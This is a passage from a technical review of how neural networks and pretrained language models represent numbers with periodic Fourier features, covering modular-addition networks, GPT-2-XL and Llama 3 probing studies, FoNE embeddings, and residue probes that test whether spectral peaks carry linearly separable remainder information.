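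$$L\,m\left(\frac Cm\right)^{2/L} = L\,C^{2/L}\,m^{1-2/L}.$$

A network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs has L = 2, and its penalty does not depend on the number of frequencies. Adding an embedding and an unembedding makes L at least 4, and the penalty then grows with √m. But more frequencies also reduce the total coefficient needed for a given lead over the best wrong answer. The table combines both effects for addition modulo 113, using the transformer's five frequencies with equal coefficients. Penalties are relative to the lowest in each row.

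| Weight matrices | 1 frequency | 5 frequencies | 56 frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 650 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 1 | 2.3 |

The same weight decay thus favours using all 56 frequencies in the shallow network, but favours five frequencies over all 56 in a network with an embedding and an unembedding. This rough calculation ignores attention and the course of training, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it. Training the network modulo 23 with and without a learned embedding, with everything else the same, would test the explanation directly.

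Weight decay may not be the whole explanation, because two of the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout instead still had only six or seven key frequencies. Switching weight decay off would not settle the question, because the networks might then fail to generalise. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) found that networks with 2,000 hidden neurons and no separate embedding, also trained modulo 113, did not generalise when weight decay was absent or too small. A better test would vary weight decay in networks trained on the complete table, which have no unseen pairs to generalise to.

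The number of frequencies a network needs also depends on the learning rule. Sager and colleagues kept only the strongest input frequencies in networks trained modulo 31, where there are 15 in total. Recovering 95% of the accuracy took an average of 6.7 frequencies after standard training and 9.3 after training with DFC, an alternative to backpropagation. These numbers are not directly comparable with the transformer's five, because they count only the frequencies needed for most correct answers, and a network may use others that mainly increase its confidence.

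### Why these particular frequencies

With a prime modulus, relabelling the numbers can turn any nonzero frequency into any other. A relabelled training run is exactly as likely as the original, because the starting weights for the numbers are independent random draws from the same distribution, the training pairs are a random sample, and the optimiser treats all the numbers alike. Each of the 56 frequencies therefore has the same chance of becoming a key frequency.

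Over many seeds, the average power must then be the same at every frequency. A single network with five tall peaks departs from the symmetry because training amplifies small random differences. In networks without an embedding, each neuron amplifies its own differences, so the imbalance largely averages out even within a single network. He et al. found nearly equal numbers of neurons at every nonconstant frequency in such networks. A shared embedding influences the frequencies of many neurons at once, so the imbalance remains.

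If the same frequencies kept appearing across seeds for a prime modulus, an analyst should look for something that treats some numbers differently from others, such as a nonrandom training sample or inputs that are not one-hot. For a composite modulus, training can favor some frequencies without any such cause.

### Training with a penalty on Fourier coefficients

Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, imposed sparsity directly by penalizing the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients in the embedding and unembedding. Unlike a penalty on squares, this penalty pushes small coefficients all the way to zero. The models trained up to three times faster and without the delay of grokking.

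The speed-up is evidence that sparse Fourier weights are a useful starting assumption for this task, but it doesn't show that sparsity itself helps. The random circulant inputs of Mallinar and colleagues have power at all frequencies, and they also shortened training considerably. Both methods build the cycle into the model, which may be what matters. Applying the same penalty in a random orthogonal basis could test this, because it would still favour weights that are sparse in that basis but would no longer favour waves. The Fourier penalty selects both the basis and the sparsity, so the spectrum of a model trained with it is no evidence of what ordinary training would find.

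Dalal and colleagues also trained models on several operations at once. Addition and subtraction shared the same frequencies, as expected for two operations on the same cyclic group. Addition and multiplication need the inputs in different orders, and their spectra were mixed in the same embedding dimensions, which made it harder to intervene on one without affecting the other. This may be partly because the hidden dimensions can be rotated freely, since giving each operation its own coordinates brings little benefit in ordinary training. Applying the Fourier penalty to separate groups of dimensions removed this freedom and separated the two spectra.

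## Finding periods in the number embeddings of language models

In modular addition, the modulus determines the cycle. Pretrained language models learn their number embeddings from ordinary text, where numbers have no modulus or upper limit, so an analyst looking for periods in these embeddings has to decide which numbers to include and how to treat the two ends of the list.

### The tokenizer sets the domain

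The tokenizer largely determines the first choice, because only numbers with their own token have an embedding. Llama 3 has one token for each number from 0 to 999, which is why Fu and colleagues used N = 1,000. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so it has only ten number embeddings, and a DFT over them cannot show a period longer than 10. For such a model, the analyst has to record activations at a number's last digit, after attention has brought in the earlier digits, because before that even an untrained network's activations look periodic.

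The range 0 to 999 comes from the vocabulary and is not a cycle, so frequency 1 mostly reflects the size of a number rather than a remainder. The length of the list also determines which periods fit exactly. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, analysed GPT-2-XL, which has single tokens for 0 to 520. Because 521 is prime, an ordinary DFT over these 521 numbers has no frequency with a period of exactly 2, 5 or 10. A pure wave of period 2.5 would have only about 57% of its power at the nearest frequency.

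To avoid this, they used waves with periods 520/k. Each of these waves has the same value at 0 and 520, so the transform loses any difference between those two numbers and is not exactly invertible. Leaving out the number 520 would give an ordinary DFT with the same periods.

### Addition in GPT-2-XL

GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers at most 260 so that every sum was a single token. It then answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly.

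To follow the calculation, they used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream after each layer by the unembedding matrix. This gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one. They also applied the unembedding matrix to the output of each attention and MLP layer. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and attention in layer 40 favoured numbers with the same remainder as 108 modulo 5 and 10.

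They took the Fourier transform of these logits over the possible answers and averaged the result over all test questions. In the last 15 layers, both attention and MLP outputs had peaks near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLP outputs also had strong low-frequency components, which the attention outputs lacked. The number embeddings had peaks at the same four periods.

To test whether the model relies on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered the output of every attention layer, every MLP layer, or both. The filter replaces an output x with the closest vector y that contributes nothing to the logits at the unwanted frequencies:

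$$\min_y \|x-y\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad B F W_U\, y = 0.$$

Here $W_U$ is the part of the unembedding matrix for numbers, F contains the Fourier waves, and B selects the frequencies to remove. They counted k ≥ 50 as high frequencies, which means periods of 10.4 or less, so period 10 is only just included. (Their formula for B numbers the sines and cosines separately, which would put the cut-off at a period of 20.8 if taken literally.)

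| Filtered layers | Removed frequencies | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.007 | 99.7% |
| Attention | Low | 0.035 | 99.1% |
| MLP | Low | 2.140 | 35.9% |
| Both | Low | 4.084 | 5.9% |
| Attention | High | 0.594 | 78.4% |
| MLP | High | 0.121 | 98.1% |
| Both | High | 1.860 | 27.1% |

Removing low frequencies from the MLP outputs left the model's answers off by multiples of 10, while removing high frequencies from the attention outputs left them off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and that attention mainly performs modular addition, which determines the last digit.

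The table supports a division of labour, because each filter severely harms one type of layer and barely affects the other. General damage from filtering would not produce this pattern. Removing the high band from the MLPs lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, even though that band contains 211 frequencies and the low band only 49.

The division is less clean than their summary suggests. Removing high frequencies from the MLPs raised the error rate from 0.26% to 1.90%, though they write that it does not affect performance. After the same frequencies had been removed from attention, removing them from the MLPs as well lowered accuracy from 78% to 27%. The MLPs therefore contribute a good deal of information about the last digit, most of which attention also provides.

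The filter also acts on a layer's contribution to the answer's logits, so it cannot show where the model performs the modular addition. Attention could be passing on remainders that earlier MLPs calculated.

The low frequencies play their role partly because of the choice of basis. If a layer raises the logits of all numbers near the right answer, its contribution is a smooth bump, which consists mostly of low frequencies however the layer produced it. Zhou and colleagues describe the wave of period 520 as a "mod 520" task, but no sum exceeds 520, so the answers never wrap around. When they kept only this wave in the layers' outputs, the model was exactly right about 3% of the time, and its errors formed a bell curve around the correct answer. When they kept only the wave of period 2, its answer was correctly odd or even in 99.6% of cases.

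### The same task without pretraining

Zhou and colleagues also trained the GPT-2-XL architecture on the addition questions from random weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and all its errors were within 2 of the right answer. Neither its embeddings nor its logits had high-frequency peaks. This network seems to have represented numbers as magnitudes, which is enough when sums do not wrap around. The addition task alone did not produce the peaks, so those in the pretrained model came from pretraining.

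In a second comparison, they trained GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters. Starting from random weights, it reached 54% accuracy. When they copied the number and word embeddings from the pretrained model, kept them fixed, and initialized all other weights randomly, it reached 100% with each of five seeds.

They attribute the improvement to the Fourier features in the embeddings. But pretrained embeddings also differ from random ones in other ways, such as by encoding the size of numbers. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so freezing one normally freezes the other. Removing the peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 from the copied embeddings would have shown how much of the improvement depends on them.

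The same four periods appeared in the logits of two models that had not been fine-tuned, GPT-J and Phi-2, when the prompt contained four worked examples. For the closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Zhou and colleagues could only examine the answers. Every error was a multiple of 10, which they regard as a sign of Fourier features. But this only shows that the last digit was correct. A model that added digit by digit and missed a carry would make the same kind of error.

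### The spectrum of a last-digit lookup

A model could also store the last digit without using waves. For example, it could embed n as a one-hot vector for n mod 10, which works as a lookup table with all ten digits equally far apart.

To find its spectrum over 0 to 999, take the entry for digit j, which is 1 at n = j, j + 10, j + 20 and so on. With the factor $1/\sqrt{1000}$ in front, its DFT is

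$$\hat e^{(j)}_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}}\,e^{-2\pi i k j/1000}\sum_{m=0}^{99} e^{-2\pi i k m/100}.$$

The sum equals 100 when k is a multiple of 100 and 0 otherwise. Each entry therefore has power 100²/1000 = 10 at the frequencies 0, 100, 200, …, 900 and none at any other frequency. The ten entries together have power 100 at each of these frequencies. The nonzero frequencies correspond to periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, even though the lookup doesn't encode any order of the digits or arrangement in a circle.

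An untrained model with random digit embeddings has the same five periods, since their locations don't depend on the ten vectors. Peaks at 10, 5 and 2 therefore show that the embedding contains information about the last digit, but not how it represents that digit. The sizes of the peaks are more informative. The table shows each period's share of the power, after centring, for four ways of encoding the last digit. The third row uses circles of equal size and a parity direction of the same length.

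| Encoding | 10 | 5 | 3⅓ | 2.5 | 2 | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot lookup | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 11% | 9 |
| One circle | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Circles of periods 10 and 5, plus parity | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 33% | 5 |
| Digit's size along a line | 63% | 18% | 9% | 7% | 3% | 1 |

GPT-2-XL matches none of these exactly. Its embeddings have peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, but Zhou and colleagues report no peak at 3⅓, where an equal-distance lookup would have one. They did find a peak near 3.3 in the logits when they fine-tuned the model to multiply.

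An analyst can measure the shares with less noise by removing any trend from the embeddings and then averaging those of all numbers with the same last digit. This leaves ten vectors, and their DFT gives the five shares. With 100 numbers per digit, averaging reduces the variance of independent noise by a factor of 100. The principal components of the ten vectors show how many dimensions the digit occupies. Two large components suggest a circle, while nine of similar size suggest a lookup. Averaging hides how much numbers with the same last digit differ, so these results don't show whether the digit can be read from individual embeddings.

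The model's mistakes can also help distinguish digits arranged on a circle from a lookup in which all digits are equally far apart. If the digits lie on a circle, a little noise turns a 7 into a 6 or an 8. If they are equally far apart, all nine wrong digits are equally likely, so only 22% of errors would be off by one. This test should use the units digit, because a missed carry changes the tens or hundreds digit by one under either arrangement.

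### Base-10 digits in Llama 3 and Mistral

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) started by examining errors. They asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers with a total below 1,000 and found that most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. In comparisons of two numbers that differed in a single digit, the model chose the wrong number in 6% of cases when the units differed and in 8% when the hundreds differed. A model that compared only magnitudes would do better when the hundreds differed, because those numbers are much further apart.

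They then trained a circular probe for each digit, a linear map from the hidden state to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right),$$

where t is the digit's value. They trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. On average over the layers from layer 3 onwards, the probes recovered every digit of a number in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was 20% or less. Probes that treated the whole range up to 2,000 as one circle succeeded in less than 1% of cases.

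The comparison between bases is good evidence that the models represent numbers by their decimal digits, especially since the two models split numbers into tokens differently. It is weaker evidence that the digits lie on circles, because a linear map can send the ten vectors of a one-hot lookup to ten points on a circle, so the probe would also decode a lookup perfectly.

Levy and Geva also tried to change a digit by reversing the hidden state's component in the plane of that digit's probe. This reversal is half a turn on a circle, which adds 5 modulo 10. For "375 + 0 =", reversing the tens digit should give 325. They intervened at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B and got exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a random number. About half of the answers were close, for example with the digit off by one. A close answer is weaker evidence for the hundreds digit, because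 a random number would be within 100 of the target about 19% of the time.

The intervention multiplied the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. With that much amplification, a lookup would respond like a circle. Suppose the hidden state contains a one-hot vector for digit v, and the model selects the digit with the highest entry. Reversing the circular component and multiplying it by a changes the entries to:

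| Digit | Entry | a = 1 | a = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.8 − 0.2a | 0.6 | −3.0 |
| v + 5 | 0.2 + 0.2a | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| v + 4 and v + 6 | 0.16 + 0.16a | 0.3 | 3.2 |

Without amplification, a lookup still returns v, whereas a true circle would return v + 5. At an amplification factor of a = 19, the lookup also returns v + 5, but the neighbouring digits score almost as high, which resembles the near misses that Levy and Geva observed. The smallest factor that changes the digit would therefore be more informative than the largest usable one. A high minimum would not prove a lookup, since the model may also store the digit elsewhere.

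A circle for the tens digit also differs slightly from a wave of period 100. The digit stays the same for ten numbers and then jumps, so about 97% of the circle's power is at period 100 and most of the rest is near periods 11.1 and 9.1. This difference affects how a model can add numbers by adding their angles. On a smooth wave of period 100, 15 and 27 are at 0.15 and 0.27 of a turn, which add up to 0.42, the position of 42. On a circle of tens digits, they are at 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.3, so the model has to add the carry separately. If it misses the carry, the answer is off by exactly 10, which fits the errors of Llama 3.

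### Sinusoidal probes

Each number has only one embedding, so a probe for individual numbers has to be tested on numbers it was not trained on. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, made this possible by giving the probe a fixed code for every number from 0 to 999. The probe learns to match embeddings to codes, so it can use the code of an unseen number to recognise it. They compared a code of sines and cosines with a binary code, and with regressions that predict the number or its logarithm.

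In models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, the sinusoidal probe was the most accurate and usually close to perfect. For Llama 3 1B, it failed on only four of the 1,000 numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999), all near an end of the range. This may be because the probe partly interpolates between neighbouring numbers, and those near the ends have few neighbours on one side.

All the probes had zero accuracy on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers. These controls rule out an overly flexible probe, but they do not show whether the embeddings represent numbers as sinusoids or as separate digits. Any function of the last digit is a sum of five harmonics, so a sinusoidal probe with suitable frequencies can also decode a lookup table of digits. A code with one-hot entries for the units, tens and hundreds would be a more relevant comparison than binary.

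The 2025 follow-up study *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* extends the approach beyond embeddings by probing every layer of six models on numbers in ordinary sentences. The sinusoidal probe did not perform systematically worse than the alternatives in any model.

Kadlčík and colleagues also asked whether numbers that the probe misreads cause arithmetic errors. In Llama 3 1B, 4.6% of addition errors and 0.4% of subtraction errors involved such a number. Of the four misread numbers, only the number 4 was in the range used for addition, and it appears in 0.4% of the possible pairs, so misread numbers were about eleven times as common among addition errors as expected by chance. The corresponding share for subtraction is 0.6%, so they were slightly less common among subtraction errors than expected.

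In a small intervention, they adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers until the probe read them correctly. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This suggests that the model uses some of what the probe measures, although they did not report the effect of adjusting other embeddings by a similar amount.

OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings have a much less sparse spectrum, and the sinusoidal probe performs poorly on them, yet the model makes errors in only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions. A language model can therefore do arithmetic well without clear periodic patterns in its embeddings. It may form a periodic representation in later layers or use a different kind of representation.

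### Building periods into the embedding

FoNE, short for Fourier Number Embedding, gives a model the waves from the start. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, represent any number x as a single token with a cosine and sine for each power of ten:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\right), \qquad T = 10, 100, 1000, \dots$$

Smaller periods encode the digits after the decimal point. For the number 18, the first pair represents 18 mod 10 and the second represents 18 mod 100. At the output, the model produces one pair per digit, and the decoder chooses the digit from 0 to 9 whose point on a circle best matches that pair.

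A model trained from random weights with FoNE needed 6,400 examples to reach 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition, while models with ordinary tokens needed 409,600. FoNE also shortens each number to one token and uses a different output method, so the comparison changes several things at once. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) explains that sinusoidal encodings turn addition into a simple local operation, but multiplication is more complex.

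Changing the periods gives a more controlled comparison:

| Base periods | Decimal addition | Integer addition | Multiplication | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.95% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.52% | 1.55% | 3.67% | 4.64% |
| 7 | 3.64% | 0.02% | 1.91% | 0.24% |

A circle of period 5 gives 2 and 7 the same position. If the model could determine each of six digits only modulo 5 and picked at random between the two candidates, it would be right in 1/2⁶, or 1.6%, of cases, which is very close to the results for addition. Period 10 is sufficient in this design. Waves are not strictly necessary, since encoding each digit by its size, so that 567 becomes (5, 6, 7), still reached 99.3% on decimal addition after much longer training.

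If period 10 is enough, why do pretrained models also have peaks at periods 5 and 2? Zhou and colleagues suggest that these make the representation more robust, and the geometry supports this. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring digits are 0.62 apart. Adding a circle of period 5 and a parity direction, then scaling the vectors back to length 1, increases the smallest distance between any two digits to 1.29. In a centred one-hot lookup with vectors of the same length, that distance is 1.49, the largest possible for ten digits. Each added harmonic can make a circle more like a lookup, so training that favours keeping digits apart may produce a representation between the two.

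## Testing whether a spectral peak carries usable information

Almost every set of number embeddings trained on text has spectral peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues found them in nine pretrained models, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and several recurrent networks, and in GloVe and FastText, two older sets of word vectors. Because a count of how often each number occurs in text has the same peaks, they used a stricter test, whether a linear classifier can work out n modulo the period T from the embedding of n.

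The count probably has peaks because people write round numbers more often, but it is little help in predicting a number's last digit. Suppose every multiple of 10 were more frequent than every other number, with no further pattern. A linear classifier given only the frequency could pick out the multiples of 10, but would have to assign all other numbers the same digit. It would be right for 20% of numbers, compared with 10% for guessing. A language model has to predict common tokens more often than rare ones, so its embeddings may well contain a direction for frequency, and that direction alone would produce the peaks.

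### Power at a period and the class averages

All numbers with the same remainder r modulo T form a residue class. Let N be a multiple of T, let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of class r, and let $\mu$ be the average of all embeddings. The waves that repeat every T numbers have frequencies $\ell N/T$ for $\ell = 1, \dots, T-1$, and Fu and colleagues add up their power:

$$\Phi_T = \frac1N\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} P_{\ell N/T}.$$

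Each of these waves has the same value at all N/T members of a class, so the DFT depends only on the class averages:

$$\hat e_{\ell N/T} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\,e^{-2\pi i \ell n/T} = \frac NT\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\mu_r\,e^{-2\pi i\ell r/T}.$$

The sum on the right is a DFT over the T averages. Subtracting $\mu$ from each average removes the constant term and changes no other. Since a DFT of length T multiplies total power by T,

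$$\Phi_T = \frac1N\left(\frac NT\right)^2 T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2 = N\cdot\frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2.$$

The power is N times the between-class variance, which measures how far apart the class averages are. The power at the remaining nonconstant frequencies adds up to N times the within-class variance, the spread of embeddings around their own class average.

If there is no power at these frequencies, all class averages are equal. A linear probe can still do better than chance in some cases, so Fu and colleagues' conclusion that none can is slightly too strong. Suppose the embedding is one-dimensional, with 499 of the 500 even numbers at −1 and the other at 499, and 499 of the 500 odd numbers at 1 and the other at −499. Both averages are 0, so there is no power at period 2, yet the rule "negative means even" is right for 99.8% of numbers.

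When all classes have the same average, no linear classifier can separate them perfectly, because that average would have to be on every class's side of the boundary. A logistic regression fitted to all the numbers also learns nothing, because its loss is lowest when all its weights are zero. Trained embeddings are unlikely to have the extreme outliers that would let a classifier work well without a peak, so a peak is necessary in practice.

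### A peak that a classifier cannot use

To show that a peak is not sufficient, Fu and colleagues construct the embedding

$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m,$$

where r is the remainder of n modulo T and m is the number of complete blocks of T numbers below n. Take T = 2 and N = 1,000. The even numbers are at 0, B, 2B, …, 499B, and the odd numbers are at the same positions shifted by A. The class averages differ by A, so the between-class variance is A²/4, and

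$$\Phi_2 = 1000\cdot\frac{A^2}{4} = 250A^2$$

for every value of B. On a line, a linear classifier can only choose a cut-off and call everything on one side odd. When B is tiny, the two classes form separate clusters and a cut-off between them is always right. When B is larger than A, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and the best cut-off gets 501 of the 1,000 right.

| B | Power at period 2 | Relative to the next frequency | Between-class over within-class variance | Best accuracy |
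|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001A | 250A² | 4,000,000 | 12 | 100% |
| 0.01A | 250A² | 40,000 | 0.12 | 60.0% |
| 0.1A | 250A² | 400 | 0.0012 | 51.0% |
| A | 250A² | 4 | 0.000012 | 50.1% |
| 2A | 250A² | 1 | 0.000003 | 50.1% |

The third column, which lists k and N − k separately, shows a weakness in the published proof. With B = 2A, the embedding is An, a ramp with no peak. The proof requires B to be larger than (T − 1)A, where the power at period T is less than 4 times that of its neighbours for T = 2 and less than 1.24 times for T = 10. Under the theorem, $\Phi_T$ can be made arbitrarily large, but multiplying all embeddings by a constant achieves that too.

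The row for B = 0.1A is a better example, because the peak is 400 times as high as its neighbours but the best classifier is right only 51% of the time. The peak is so high because the DFT averages over 500 even and 500 odd numbers, which cancels most of the spread within each class. A classifier, like the model itself, has to work from one embedding at a time.

A and B must lie along the same line. The web summary by Fu and colleagues describes them as vectors on independent axes, but a probe could then ignore the axis of B and read the remainder from the axis of A without error.

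### Noise within the classes

Real embeddings have many dimensions, and a linear probe can choose the most favourable direction. For a direction v, the Fisher ratio divides the between-class variance along v by the within-class variance along v. With $S_B$ and $S_W$ as the matrices of between-class and within-class variance, the best achievable ratio is

$$\lambda = \max_v \frac{v^TS_Bv}{v^TS_Wv}.$$

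The power spectrum can't determine this ratio because it sums power across all the dimensions. Suppose the average embeddings of even and odd numbers are 1 apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 along the first axis and 1 along the second. If the averages differ along the first axis, the ratio is 25 and a classifier is almost always right. If they differ along the second, the ratio is 0.25 and accuracy is about 69% for normally distributed noise. The power spectrum can be the same in both cases.

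Fu and colleagues derive limits on the ratio from the power and the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $S_W$:

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N(T-1)\,\lambda_{\max}(S_W)} \le \lambda \le \frac{\Phi_T}{N\,\lambda_{\min}(S_W)}.$$

The two limits differ by a factor of T − 1 times the condition number of $S_W$ (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest). In one trained LSTM, the condition number was 8,569, so at T = 10 the limits differed by a factor of about 77,000 and the power gave almost no information about separability.

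### Running a residue probe

A residue probe tests separability directly:

1. Take the numbers 0 to N − 1, with N a multiple of T so that all classes have the same size. For T = 3, use 0 to 998.
2. Leave any trend in the embeddings. Subtracting a line in n helps before a DFT, but it uses n itself and can give the probe the answer. In the example with B = 0.1A, it would leave nearly the same value for all even numbers and another for all odd ones, raising accuracy from 51% to 100%.
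3. Split the numbers at random into a training set and a test set, with every class equally represented in both.
4. Fit a logistic regression on the training set. Penalise large weights, and choose the strength of the penalty without looking at the test set.
5. Measure accuracy on the test set and correct it for guessing.
6. Repeat the procedure with the embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers, and again with token frequency as the only input.

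The test set is essential because a linear classifier would reach perfect accuracy on the training numbers even if their embeddings were random vectors. The models that Fu and colleagues trained have 1,024-dimensional embeddings, and in that many dimensions a linear classifier can fit any labelling of 1,000 points unless the points are specially arranged.

For step 5, they use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect classification:

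$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}.$$

At T = 10, a kappa of 85% means an accuracy of about 87%. Guessing on 200 test numbers gives kappas that vary by about 2.4 percentage points around zero.

In eight pretrained models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, kappa was at least 98% for T = 2, 5 and 10. Other remainders were harder, as these five models show:

| Model | T = 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
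|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8% | −10.4% | 98.4% | −12.8% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 34.3% | 99.7% | −7.1% | 99.8% |
| Mamba 2.8B | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 5.7% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | −10.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 84.4% | 99.9% |

The negative values are too large to be noise. For GPT-2 XL, −12.8% at T = 7 means an accuracy of 3%, compared with 14% for guessing. This is likely because nearby numbers have similar embeddings. The probe then tends to give an unseen number a neighbour's remainder, and n − 1 and n + 1 never have the same remainder as n. The true baseline for a smooth embedding is therefore below zero, which shuffling the embeddings would not reveal.

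Fu and colleagues also probed the hidden state at the last token of numbers up to 999,999. In Llama 3 8B, kappa was 92% for T = 1,000 but around zero for T = 7. They consider this a harder test because the last token does not determine the whole number. But 90% of these numbers have six digits, which Llama 3 splits into two three-digit tokens, so the last token usually does determine n modulo 1,000. The result for T = 7 is more informative because n modulo 7 depends on both tokens.

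Residue probes only work for whole-number periods. In the modulo 113 network, frequency 14 has a period of about 8.07, so it has no residue classes to probe, although the network clearly uses that wave.

### Which patterns in the text make remainders readable

To find out where separable classes come from, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They changed either the text or how much of it the model could see at once. All versions kept nearly the same peaks, but the probe's results differed widely:

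| Training condition | Kappa at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text, context of 1,024 tokens | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8% |
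| Every number resampled independently | Chance |

Resampling replaced each number with one drawn at random according to how often each number appears overall. This preserved the number frequencies but removed any relation to the surrounding words and to other numbers. The spectral peaks remained and the probe failed, so number frequencies alone can produce the peaks but not separable classes.

Swapping replaced all the numbers in a text with numbers that appeared consecutively in other documents. The new numbers still followed one another naturally but no longer matched the words around them, so the remaining 28.8% must come from how numbers follow each other. When only one number was visible at a time, the model could learn only from the words around that number, and it reached 45.0%. Both the sequence of numbers and the surrounding words therefore contribute.

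The condition with one visible number also shortens the context, because it cuts the text midway between neighbouring numbers. Some of the drop from 85.4% could come from the missing words. Cutting the text into pieces of the same lengths at random places would separate the two effects.

In the model trained on the original text, kappa was 96.1% for T = 2 but only 63.5% for T = 5, which corresponds to an accuracy of 71%. The probe for T = 10 was right for 87% of numbers, and n modulo 10 determines n modulo 5, so the embedding contained much information about n modulo 5 that the linear probe for T = 5 missed. That probe has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 in the same class, and these may be far apart in the embedding. A low score for one T therefore does not show that the remainder is missing.

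### Architecture and optimiser

The same text gave different results in different architectures. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent networks that update their memory linearly, and AdamW and Muon are rules for updating weights during training.

| Architecture | Kappa at T = 10, Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
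| LSTM | Not trained | Near chance |

The LSTM had more power at T = 10 than the transformer, but its Fisher ratio was about a hundred times smaller. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the token frequencies, and Fu and colleagues suggest that its number embeddings contain little besides token frequency information. Word2vec and PPMI word vectors trained on the same text came in between, at 29.3% and 27.1%.

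The fair comparison for the LSTM is the transformer's 72.1%, since both used AdamW. The LSTM also had fewer parameters outside its embeddings, 101 million to the transformer's 189 million. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference, which Fu and colleagues take as evidence that the failure is due to its architecture rather than its capacity. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised kappa to 85% at T = 2 and 39% at T = 10. It also lowered the condition number of $S_W$ from 8,569 to 1,048. The failure may therefore be due more to the difficulty of training a deep LSTM than to recurrence. Comparing the two architectures at the same language-modelling loss would help settle this.

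### Learning remainders from addition

Models can also learn separable classes from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from random weights on additions with numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits. Each token of the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i+b_i+\gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. The model therefore has to solve addition modulo 1,000 at every position, although the task never mentions a modulus. With both optimisers, the embeddings developed sharp peaks, and kappa was nearly perfect for T = 2, 5 and 10.

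When all numbers and sums were below 1,000 and each fitted in one token, the results depended on the optimiser and the random seed, and kappa stayed near chance. With AdamW, one of the two runs generalised suddenly and the other never did. Sums below 1,000 are the same modulo 1,000 as modulo 1,111, so the task does not favour periods that divide 1,000. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2-XL developed no high-frequency peaks when trained from random weights on single-token sums.

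The networks trained with Muon had spectral peaks, but at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. A probe for remainders modulo 2, 5 or 10 would miss a computation that uses other periods, so its failure on these networks doesn't rule out a periodic mechanism.

The clearest evidence that tokenization matters comes from six-digit addition, where only the tokenizer changed. The model learned both the spectral peaks and the remainders with three-digit tokens, but neither with six-digit tokens.

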